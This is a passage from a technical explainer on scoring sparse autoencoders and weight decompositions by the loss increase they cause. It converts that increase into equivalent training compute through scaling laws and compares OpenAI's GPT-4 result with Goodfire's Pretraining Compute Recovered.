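Real data can be much noisier. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual's research log on Pythia models, uses 200 sequences of 256 tokens, about 51,000 tokens in all. For an autoencoder with 64 active latents on Pythia-410M, the loss increase was 19% of the clean loss, and even with pairing, the interval ran from 12.5% to 27%. Yin and colleagues use a larger sample of 3,200 windows of 128 tokens, about 410,000 in all, and Lieberum and colleagues use 2,048 sequences of 1,024, about 2.1 million.

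Part of the noise comes from a minority of very bad reconstructions. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a study of GPT-2 small, compared reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as the random vectors did, and many others changed them far more. With few sequences, a handful of such cases can dominate the mean and make the symmetric interval unreliable. The intervals in the research log instead come from resampling whole sequences with replacement 5,000 times (the bootstrap), and they extend further towards high damage. The bootstrap is also useful here because each resampled loss can be put through the reference curve separately, although Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average over many questions.

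### Typical sizes

Yin and colleagues give measurements from 2026 for many public autoencoders. On GPT-2 small, the increase of 0.142 nats quoted earlier is for a ReLU autoencoder with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 51, and the increase of 0.114 nats is for a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32. The table gives the loss increases they measured, in nats per token, for TopK autoencoders at layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

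| L0 | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.521 | 0.353 | 0.276 |
| 40 | 0.339 | 0.235 | 0.170 |
| 80 | 0.222 | 0.154 | 0.114 |
| 160 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.071 |
| 320 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| 640 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Loss increases of 0.1 to 0.4 nats are normal for these small models at the sparsities where people usually want to interpret the latents. The much lower values in the last row come from autoencoders that use 640 latents to describe 768 numbers. Older designs increase the loss more. For example, a ReLU autoencoder with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 44 raises it by 0.728 nats.

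Results from different protocols do not agree well. Delisle and Tan's 0.159 nats for Pythia-160M, with 64 active latents, is well below the 0.22 to 0.34 the table suggests, even though their autoencoder had slightly fewer latents than any in the table. Differences in text, layer or autoencoder training could explain the gap.

### Signs of a faulty measurement

Some results should send a researcher back to the code or the test text before any conversion to compute:

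- The loss increase is exactly zero. The replacement probably never happened.
- The spliced-in loss is close to uniform guessing, although the autoencoder has a good published score. The usual suspects are rescaling that nobody undid and a wrong layer.
- The measured L0 is far from the published one, which suggests that the inputs have the wrong scale or offset.
- The loss increase jumps at one position and stays high. The windows are probably longer than the autoencoder's training sequences.
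- The loss increase is clearly negative. This can be real, but it often means that the text is unlike the subject model's pretraining data.
- The clean loss does not land on the reference curve at the subject model's own training compute. The text, context length or averaging rule may then differ between the two measurements, and the spliced-in loss will be off as well.

A large loss increase alone does not prove a fault. In the GPT-2 small study, reconstructions raised the loss two to four times as much as random errors of the same size. A large increase may also mean that the autoencoder needs more training. In the research log, an autoencoder with eight active latents on Pythia-70M raised the loss by 66% after training on 10 million tokens, and a new one trained on 50 million tokens raised it by 33%.

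Rounding error in the loss increase is easy to miss. Yin and colleagues' loss increases for Gemma 2 2B come in steps of 1/64 (about 0.016 nats) because the benchmark computed them in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. The loss increase appears to halve from 0.031 to 0.016 nats, but this is a change from two steps to one, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. Lieberum and colleagues found that running the model and the autoencoder in bfloat16 made a negligible difference to the loss increase. It is therefore probably enough to compute and average the losses in 32-bit numbers, even if the model itself runs in 16-bit.

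## Building the reference curve and converting the loss

With enough trained models, a researcher can read the equivalent compute directly from the reference curve. The algebra is still useful because it shows which features of the curve determine the result and how much a small error affects it.

### The conversion formula

Researchers usually describe the curve as a power law that flattens towards a floor:

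$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\gamma}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute. $A$ sets the size of the part that training can remove, and $\gamma$ sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats this form as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

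Let $L_c$ be the clean loss, $\Delta$ the loss increase and $C'$ the equivalent compute. If the subject model lies on the curve, then

$$L_c - E = A\,C^{-\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_c + \Delta - E = A\,(C')^{-\gamma}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $A$ and leaves the equivalent compute fraction:

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_c - E}{L_c + \Delta - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

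The unit of compute cancels too, so the formula works even if the subject model's training compute is undisclosed. The result depends on the exponent $\gamma$ and on the size of the loss increase relative to the reducible loss, $L_c - E$. For language models $\gamma$ is small, so the power $1/\gamma$ is large. If $1/\gamma$ is 6, a 10% increase in the reducible loss cuts the equivalent compute by about 44%.

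### A worked example

The best-known public law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The second term is the loss due to limited model size $N$, and the third is the loss due to limited training tokens $D$. A curve in compute alone requires a rule for dividing the compute between the two. The usual rule picks the $N$ and $D$ with the lowest loss among all pairs that satisfy $C = 6ND$. Write $\alpha$ for the size exponent and $\beta$ for the data exponent. The best $N$ then grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Both terms shrink as the same power of compute, so their sum is a single power law with exponent

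$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.62} \approx 0.154.$$

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the law gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats. The reducible loss is about 0.25 nats. Suppose an autoencoder raises Chinchilla's loss by 0.105 nats. The equivalent compute fraction is

$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.355}\right)^{1/0.154} \approx 0.10.$$

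An increase of 0.05 nats would be equivalent to using about 30% of Chinchilla's training compute, and an increase of 0.01 nats to using about 77%. Such small increases in loss reduce the equivalent compute this much because the curve is nearly flat at Chinchilla's scale, where the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 0.106 nats.

These figures are illustrative. Neither the law nor the autoencoder is related to GPT-4, and the answer matches OpenAI's 10% only because the example uses 0.105 nats, a value chosen for convenience.

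The example also shows how precise the measurement has to be. If the true increase were 0.095 nats, the fraction would be 12%, and at 0.115 nats it would be 8.5%. For small errors, the relative error in the fraction is roughly the error in the spliced-in loss divided by $\gamma(L_c + \Delta - E)$. Here, an error of 0.01 nats produces a relative error of about 18%. A confidence interval of ±0.003 nats would put the fraction between 9.6% and 10.8%, if the curve were exact.

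### The same damage on other published curves

The curve is usually the larger source of error. The table shows the same 0.105 nats converted with five published sets of parameters. Chinchilla's clean loss is the value each law predicts, except for the law without a floor, where it is set to 1.94.

| Reference curve | Irreducible loss | Compute exponent | Clean loss | Equivalent compute fraction |
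|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law without a floor | none | 0.050 | 1.94 | 35% |
| Chinchilla law, rounded as published | 1.69 | 0.154 | 1.94 | 10% |
| Chinchilla law, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.155 | 1.92 | 8.6% |
| 2024 refit, five outlying runs dropped | 1.817 | 0.178 | 1.97 | 5.6% |
| 2024 refit, all runs kept | 1.89 | 0.196 | 2.01 | 4.4% |

The first row uses the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no irreducible loss, so the formula becomes $(1.94/2.045)^{20}$. They also derived an exponent of 0.054 from their other fits, which would give 38%, and measured 0.057 in runs with a fixed batch size, which would give 40%.

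The missing floor accounts for most of the gap between this row and the others. The 0.105 nats is 5% of the whole loss, but 42% of the reducible loss when the floor is 1.69. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to level off because language has non-zero entropy, and they estimated that it would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's training took about 6,800, so the 35% comes from a part of the curve near where they expected the trend to fail.

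They also gave a good reason to subtract a floor. Adding random tokens to the text would raise every model's loss by the same constant without making any model worse, so the distance from the noise floor would be the more meaningful measure. In the conversion formula, such a constant raises $L_c$ and $E$ equally and leaves the fraction unchanged, whereas a law without a floor would give a different fraction.

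The refit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 245 of the original runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. It found that the original optimiser had stopped before reaching the best parameters, and that the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

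The refit describes those experiments better. It fits the reconstructed losses more closely and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original parameters imply about 70. But the reconstructed losses were read from a colour scale, so they are accurate only to about 0.01 nats. The refit is also sensitive to the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, and nobody knows why their losses were so high.

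All four laws with a floor describe the same set of experiments, but their results differ by more than a factor of two. Mixing the laws adds further error. For example, putting the rounded law's clean loss of 1.94 into the refit's formula gives 3.1%, because the reducible loss shrinks from 0.157 to 0.123 nats.

### Why the floor and the exponent matter so much

The reducible loss is the small difference between the loss and the floor $E$, so a modest error in $E$ causes a large relative error in the reducible loss. In the worked example, raising or lowering $E$ by 0.03 nats, the refit's standard error for $E$, changes the result to 7.9% or 12.6%. A shift of 0.1 nats changes it to 3.2% or 18%. The result also depends on the exponent, because the conversion uses its inverse as a power. With $E$ held at 1.69, exponents of 0.14 and 0.17 give 8% and 13%.

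In a real fit, the two parameters depend on each other. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, so the rest has to fall faster to pass through the measured points. Different pairs of values can therefore give curves that nearly match within the range of the data but diverge beyond it.

The unrounded Chinchilla law and the refit agree more closely inside the range of the experiments than outside it. For a model of 2.8 billion parameters trained with 10²¹ FLOPs, which is well inside the range, they predict clean losses of 2.297 and 2.306, respectively, and convert an increase of 0.105 nats into 36% and 34% of the model's training compute. Chinchilla is far outside the range, with over four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and about 200 times the largest compute budget in the fixed-compute experiments. For Chinchilla, the two laws predict clean losses of 1.921 and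 1.974, and the same increase converts to 8.6% and 5.6%.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far such curves can diverge. For four sets of training runs from the literature, they fitted a scaling law in the standard way, then searched for other parameters that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

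Part of that spread arose because the standard search missed the best fit, leaving fitting errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimisation does not remove the problem, since two fits within 1% of the optimum on a synthetic data set still differed by a factor of 75. *Skaling* (2026) also found that, on a large collection of training runs, the error of the Chinchilla form was about three times as large in far extrapolation as in interpolation.

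### Interpolating between measured models

Forecasters have to extrapolate because they want the loss of a model that nobody has trained. Converting a spliced-in loss is easier. The equivalent compute is lower than the subject model's compute, so smaller models can bracket it. Suppose one model has compute $C_1$ and loss $L_1$, and a larger one has compute $C_2$ and loss $L_2$, with the spliced-in loss $L_s$ between the two losses. A straight line in the logarithm of compute gives

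$$\ln C' = \ln C_1 + \frac{L_1 - L_s}{L_1 - L_2}\,\ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

Interpolating linearly between measured models requires no estimate of the loss floor or the exponent. It slightly overstates the compute fraction, because the true curve lies below the straight line and reaches the same loss with less compute. On the Chinchilla curve, an increase of 0.05 nats corresponds to 30.5%. Interpolation gives 34% when the models are a factor of ten apart in compute, and 30.7% when they are a factor of three apart. A fitted curve can remove the remaining bias, and its parameters hardly matter if there are measured models on both sides of the equivalent compute.

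For example, Pythia-6.9B has a spliced-in loss of 3.205, which falls between the clean losses of Pythia-160M (3.953) and Pythia-1.4B (3.190). Interpolating between them gives 19% of Pythia-6.9B's pretraining compute, consistent with the earlier estimate of about a fifth or slightly less. Pythia-1.4B is almost nine times the size of Pythia-160M, but the spliced-in loss is so close to Pythia-1.4B's that this gap has little effect on the estimate.

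### A model ladder

The models with compute just above and below the equivalent compute should differ from the subject model only in scale. A model ladder is a series of models trained with one recipe at increasing compute, such as the GPT-4 series that Gao and colleagues describe. Every model in the ladder should share the subject model's architecture, data and tokenizer, finish its own learning-rate schedule, and use about the same number of tokens per parameter as the subject model. The researcher measures each model's clean loss under the same conditions as the spliced-in loss.

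A curve built from smaller models is the best one available, but it also takes the most compute to produce. The models that matter are those trained with close to the equivalent compute being estimated. If the result is 10% of the subject model's compute, bracketing it with models at 5% and 20% would take another 25% of the subject model's training compute, unless somebody had already trained them. Gao argued on the Alignment Forum that smaller models take little compute to train, which is true of models much smaller than the subject model.

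### The subject model's own checkpoints

Building the curve from checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, takes less compute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a training curve this way for their own decomposition method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Checkpoints automatically match the subject model's architecture, tokenizer and data. Because the model size is fixed, the compute fraction is the fraction of training steps completed.

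The Pythia models have 154 public checkpoints each. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), these were saved at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints are 0.7% of the run apart. The same paper reports a defective checkpoint for Pythia-1B at step 116,000, so it is wise to check that a matching checkpoint's loss is consistent with those of its neighbours.

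The slope of such a curve varies greatly. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), Pythia-160M's loss falls from 5.43 nats at step 1,000 to 4.71 at step 2,000, a drop of 0.72 nats for one doubling of compute, but the curve is much flatter towards the end.

For a subject model trained near the compute-optimal point, checkpoints usually give a higher fraction than a ladder. One reason is model size. A checkpoint of Chinchilla at a tenth of its compute is a 70-billion-parameter model that has seen only 140 billion tokens. A smaller model trained on more text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. Keeping $N$ at 70 billion in the published law and reducing only the tokens, an increase of 0.105 nats corresponds to

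$$\left(\frac{0.163}{0.163 + 0.105}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 0.17.$$

The same damage scores 17% instead of 10%.

The other reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually, and the final reduction lowers the loss considerably. Under the common cosine schedule, which falls to a tenth of the peak, the rate 17% of the way through training is still about 94% of the peak. A model trained for only that long would have completed its own schedule and finished at a tenth of the peak.

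Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were noticeably worse when the planned schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual run. For a checkpoint at 17% of the compute, the schedule is almost six times too long. If we assume that this leaves its loss 0.05 nats above that of a finished run of the same length, the matching checkpoint would move from 17% to 35% of the compute. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) says that a checkpoint halfway through a cosine run is not equivalent to a midpoint of a longer one, because the planned endpoint affects every step. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) says that predictions of loss during training are unreliable when they ignore the learning rate.

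*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that fits to full training curves predict losses well, and recommends using intermediate checkpoints as well as finished models. That is good advice for forecasting a loss, but converting a loss to compute requires more accuracy. A 1% error in the worked example's clean loss is about 0.02 nats, and an error of that size in the loss increase would put the result anywhere from 7% to 15%.

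*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tests a schedule that offers a way to finish the unfinished runs. It holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. For a model of 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine runs almost perfectly. A cooldown can start from any checkpoint saved during the constant phase, so a researcher could get a finished model at 10% of the original compute by loading the checkpoint at 8% and using another 2% for the cooldown.

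This should also work approximately from an early checkpoint of a cosine run, where the learning rate has barely fallen, if the developers released the optimiser's state and the data. *Survey of Optimizers* cautions that the best peak rate may depend on the planned number of tokens. Averaging the weights of nearby checkpoints takes no further training and closes part of the gap, but in the 2024 experiments it did not reach the losses of a proper cooldown. Neither method removes the effect of model size.

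### A published law

A scaling law from the literature takes no extra work to use, but it is the least trustworthy option for a specific subject model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs on the Line* that laws relating compute to loss depend on the data, architecture and optimisation settings, so applying them to another setup is not trivial.

A difference in tokenizers alone can cause an error nearly as large as the effect being measured. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) notes that the Chinchilla law does not transfer directly to its own dataset and tokenizer. It multiplies the loss by 0.959 as a rough correction between vocabularies of 50,000 and 32,000 tokens. At a loss of 1.94 nats, this correction lowers the loss by 0.08 nats, compared with the loss increase of 0.105 nats in the worked example.

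The two-variable laws have one advantage, as Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* emphasises, in that they give a loss for any combination of model size and token count. They can therefore show in advance how the choice of curve will affect a conversion, even when their absolute losses do not apply. This is particularly useful for models that were not meant to be compute-optimal.

### When the clean loss lies off the curve

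The conversion formula assumes that the subject model is on the reference curve, and small departures from the curve have large effects on the result. Even Chinchilla is off the compute-optimal curve derived from the rounded Chinchilla law. With Chinchilla's compute, the optimum under that law is about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, for a loss of 1.930 instead of Chinchilla's 1.937. A model on the curve reaches 1.937 with 84% of Chinchilla's compute. With no autoencoder inserted, Chinchilla would therefore score 84%, and Gopher, which was trained on about one token per parameter, would score 25%.

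*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train many small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. The extra training lowers the loss, but by less than training a larger model with the same compute would have.

Pythia-160M is an extreme case because it was trained on about 300 billion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. For one of its TopK autoencoders, with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 160, Yin and colleagues measured a loss increase of 0.125 nats. The refitted Chinchilla law can show how much the choice of curve matters here, although Pythia's data and tokenizer differ from those behind the law. Under the refit, the model's reducible loss is 0.808 nats, of which 0.676 comes from its small size and only 0.132 from limited data.

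| What the spliced model is compared with | Equivalent compute fraction |
|---|---|
| Compute-optimal models, as a share of Pythia-160M's actual compute | 9% |
| Compute-optimal models, as a share of the compute that matches the clean loss | 45% |
| Smaller models with the same number of tokens per parameter | 44% |
| Models of the same size trained on fewer tokens, each with a finished schedule | 16% |

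The 9% mostly reflects how Pythia-160M was trained. Even without the autoencoder, the model would score only 21% on the same basis. Dividing by the compute that matches the clean loss removes this effect and gives 45%, close to the 44% from a ladder with the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Pythia-160M.

The last row reverses the usual relation between checkpoints and ladders. Late in training, extra tokens help such a small model so little that a modest loss increase is equivalent to losing most of the run's compute. With real checkpoints, the unfinished learning-rate schedule would bring the 16% back up by an amount that would have to be measured.

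If a clean loss lies off the curve and the measurement is sound, the best remedy is a ladder that copies the subject model's ratio of tokens to parameters. Without one, the researcher can convert both losses on the available curve and divide the spliced model's equivalent compute by the clean model's:

$$\frac{C(L_s)}{C(L_c)}$$

This ratio is 100% when the autoencoder does no damage. Dividing by the actual training compute doesn't guarantee that, because a subject model with a better training recipe than the reference models can lie below the curve, and even a damaged version of it could then score more than 100%. Putting a measured clean loss into the conversion formula gives this ratio automatically, so a paper that uses the formula should also report how far the clean loss was from the curve.

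## The two published measurements

When Bushnaq and colleagues published an equivalent compute fraction in May 2026, they knew of only one other published figure, the 10% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 two years earlier. The two experiments differed greatly in method and scale. OpenAI's researchers inserted a single very large autoencoder into GPT-4, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weight matrices of a model trained with roughly a millionth of GPT-4's compute.

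### The autoencoder in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. It was too big for one processor, so they split it into 512 pieces. Its input is the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. They chose a layer near the end because the stream there should hold many features, but not so near the end that the layer was already specialised for predicting the next token.

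An earlier layer of GPT-4 would probably have given a better score. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that reconstructions raised the loss more when spliced into later layers, although those layers were better for recovering features the researchers expected to find.

Very large autoencoders tend to have many dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as latents that have not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests, and they cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training term that makes dead latents predict the error left by the active ones. In the GPT-4 autoencoder, only 7% of latents were dead, so about 15 million were in use.

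The researchers ran out of compute before this autoencoder converged, so more training would presumably have raised the 10% figure. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew as roughly the 0.65 power of the number of latents, so 16 million latents need about six times as many tokens as one million.

The 2025 conference version of the paper repeats both 2024 results, the 10% compute figure and the zero-ablation score of 98.2%. It also repeats the warning that 64 tokens of context may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. The loss used to calculate the 10% figure measures only how well GPT-4 predicts text from a few dozen preceding tokens. A longer context would change both the spliced-in loss and the reference curve, so it could raise or lower the 10% figure.

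### What the paper leaves out

Gao and colleagues give the compute result a single sentence, and nobody outside OpenAI could recalculate it from the paper. They do not state:

- the clean loss, the spliced-in loss or the difference between them
- the number of latents active per token in the 16-million-latent autoencoder
- the text they measured the loss on
- the reference curve, or which models it passes through
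- any error range, or how far they rounded the 10%

The reference curve was probably a good one, because OpenAI had a model ladder, the GPT-4 series. One of the paper's plots shows autoencoders trained on models in this series, from GPT-4 itself down to a model with about a millionth of its compute. The plot illustrates that larger subject models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and the paper doesn't say that the 10% came from this ladder. OpenAI probably had no better curve to use, but how closely the models were spaced around a tenth of GPT-4's compute is unknown.

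The missing loss increase can be roughly estimated from the zero-ablation score. A score of 98.2% means the increase was 1.8% of the gap between GPT-4's clean and zero-ablated losses, which the paper also omits. In the earlier Gemma examples, the gap was 9.5 nats for the 2B model and 27.8 nats for the 7B model. If GPT-4's gap were the same size as one of these, its loss increase would be 0.17 or 0.50 nats. The paper also plots loss increases for other GPT-4 autoencoders, with 128 active latents, on an axis that runs from about 0.4 to 1 nat, although the researchers were less confident about those runs than about the GPT-2 ones. The largest autoencoder probably increased the loss less than most of these did, so a few tenths of a nat is a reasonable guess.

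The Chinchilla law would not have predicted this. Epoch AI, which tracks the training compute of notable models, estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Under the rounded law, a compute-optimal model with that budget has a reducible loss of 0.14 nats, and cutting compute tenfold adds only about 0.06 nats. If GPT-4's loss had risen by 0.06 nats, a score of 98.2% would imply that zero ablation raises the loss by only about 3 nats, far less than zeroing a residual stream usually does. More likely, loss fell faster with compute on OpenAI's test than the law predicts. The test's tokenizer, data and 64-token windows could all contribute to that.

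Under the Chinchilla law, a loss increase of 0.17 nats would convert to about 0.5% of GPT-4's compute instead of 10%.

The same guess gives a rough idea of the missing error range. If a tenfold cut in compute raised the loss by 0.17 nats on OpenAI's curve, an error of 0.01 nats in the spliced-in loss would have moved the result from 10% to roughly 9% or 11%. If the cut raised the loss by 0.5 nats, the result would have moved even less. Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to have changed the 10% figure much, provided OpenAI used a reasonably large sample and the curve was sound.

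### What a tenth of GPT-4's compute buys

OpenAI's blog post *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the paper on the day it came out, describes the spliced model as equivalent to one trained with "roughly 10x less compute". This means the same as "10% of the pretraining compute". Either phrase is easy to misremember as "10% less compute", which would mean 90% of it. Under the Chinchilla law, cutting a model's compute by 90% raises its loss 26 times as much as cutting it by 10%.

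A tenth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, by Epoch AI's estimate. This figure lies between those for two Chinese models in Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V2 at 1.0 × 10²⁴ and Qwen-2 at 3.0 × 10²⁴. It is about seven times the compute of GPT-3, a little under halfway from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale. It also falls within the range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

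These comparisons are only as accurate as Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch based on the training hardware and the length of the run and marks as low-precision. If that estimate is off by a factor of two, the figure of 2.1 × 10²⁴ is too, but the 10% would not change.

The comparisons also cover only training compute. GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted matches, in loss, a model trained the way GPT-4 was with a tenth of the compute. Developers have since learned to train better models with the same compute, so DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4o mini could easily be better than a small GPT-4 with similar training compute. The result is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted behaves like either of them.

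The 10% figure also doesn't carry over to newer models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, used about 22 times as much training compute. Larger subject models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, so splicing a 16-million-latent autoencoder into a model of that size would probably raise its loss more than it raised GPT-4's.

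### How later descriptions change the result

The paper gives the 10% figure as an example of a more natural way to score an autoencoder. The blog post lists it under limitations, as evidence that the autoencoder does not capture all of GPT-4's behaviour. That is a fair use of the figure, but OpenAI replaced "language modeling loss" with "performance", a much broader word. The post also leaves out the 64-token contexts, the position of the layer and the unfinished training, though another item on the list mentions that an autoencoder finds features at only one point in the model.

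The post goes on to suggest that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may need billions or trillions of features. More latents would help, but the paper's own fit suggests that they would not be enough. Gao and colleagues predict the reconstruction error of a converged GPT-4 autoencoder from its number of latents $n$ and active latents $k$:

$$e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

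The formula gives the error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the mean activation. The second term does not contain $n$, so adding latents cannot reduce it. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.23 for 16 million latents, 0.20 for a billion and 0.18 for a trillion. These are long extrapolations, since the autoencoders in the plotted fit had fewer than a million latents. The researchers also found that, with $k$ fixed, the loss increase follows a power law in the reconstruction error. If both trends held, the loss increase and the equivalent compute fraction would also level off as latents were added.

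Bushnaq and colleagues cite the result in more detail, mentioning the 16 million latents and saying that the autoencoder replaced "a single layer" of GPT-4. That phrase is slightly misleading, because every layer still runs and the autoencoder replaces the whole residual stream at one depth.

The 2026 paper also changes the definition of the score, which it credits to Gao and colleagues. They meant the compute needed to train a language model with a comparable loss, and the natural reading is that this is a separate, smaller model that has finished its training. The 2026 paper uses the subject model's own training curve and defines the score as the share of pretraining after which the unfinished model first reached the spliced model's loss. The two definitions can give quite different percentages. A reader who applies the newer one to the older result would conclude that the spliced GPT-4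 predicts text as well as GPT-4 did a tenth of the way through its training, which OpenAI never reported.

### A small model rebuilt from parts of its weights

Bushnaq and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere, called their version of the score Pretraining Compute Recovered. They studied a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they trained on part of the Pile.

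Their method decomposes weights instead of activations, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the incoming activations and adds to the output along one direction. A second network gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token. Training lowers these importances as far as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones, even when the unimportant subcomponents are partly or wholly switched off. Some combinations of subcomponents to switch off are chosen at random, and an optimiser chooses others to disrupt the predictions as much as possible.

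The researchers decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the four layers into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. A token needs 205 of them on average. To score the decomposition, they ran the model on the subcomponents alone and measured its loss on validation text. They then found the point where the original model's training curve had reached the same loss.

The table gives their losses and scores. The last column shows the learning rate at the matching point of the original run as a fraction of its peak, calculated here from the training details in their appendix.

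| Subcomponents in use | Loss (nats per token) | Loss increase | Compute recovered | Learning rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | none | 100% | 10% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% | 17% |
| All, with less important ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% | 85% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% | 97% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% | 97% |
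| All, each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% | 98% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% | 99% |

The 82.4% mainly measures whether the subcomponents add up to the original weights. It is not a score for a sparse description, because only the remainder was left out. It also reflects how flat the end of the training curve is, since the last 18% of the run lowered the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

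The 26.9% also comes from a somewhat different test than readers of the autoencoder literature would expect. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 gets a random strength between 0 and 1, so it keeps half its strength on average. The closest counterpart to a sparse autoencoder is a model that keeps the important subcomponents and drops the rest entirely, which scores between 8.0% and 11.8%, depending on the threshold.

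The damage can be worse than in any of these settings. When an optimiser chose which unimportant subcomponents to weaken, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. The researchers report no compute score for these runs. They argue that complete robustness would be too strict a demand, because an unrestricted optimiser can add up many small, harmless errors into a large one, but they would have liked more than they got.

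They also warn that it would be easy to inflate the scores for the importance-based settings. If they had trained directly on the predictions of the model with only its important subcomponents, they could have made its loss almost perfect, and so raised the equivalent compute fraction close to 100%, without capturing more of how the original model works.

### How the training curve affects these scores

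The subject model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, about 52 billion tokens in all. After a short warm-up, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. All the scores below 30% therefore match checkpoints saved while the learning rate was still high, so they are somewhat higher than a comparison with finished models of the same size would give.

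A second effect works in the opposite direction and is probably larger. The model was trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. As with Pythia-160M, the training curve of such a model gives lower scores than a ladder of smaller models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters does.

The refitted Chinchilla law from the previous section gives a rough size for the effect, although its data and tokenizer differ from Goodfire's. Under that law, the loss increases of 0.13, 0.23 and 0.31 nats convert to 55%, 36% and 26% of the subject model's compute on such a ladder, compared with 26.9%, 11.8% and 8.0% on the training curve. Changing the reference curve could therefore double or triple the published scores for the same decomposition.

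### Whether 8% to 27% is better than 10%

Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method "compares favorably" with OpenAI's autoencoder. They recovered between 8% and 27% with the whole model decomposed, while the autoencoder recovered 10% at one layer. They add in a footnote that the comparison assumes the two models are similarly compute-optimal, which may not be true. The table shows many other differences between the two measurements.

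| | Gao and colleagues | Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model's training compute | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs (estimate) | about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Replaced part | residual stream at one depth | 24 weight matrices |
| Dictionary | 16 million latents | 38,912 subcomponents |
| Active per token | not stated | 205 across all matrices |
| Training objective | small reconstruction error | unchanged predictions |
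| Context length | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Reference curve | not stated, probably a ladder | subject model's training curve |
| Loss increase | not stated | 0.13 to 0.31 nats |
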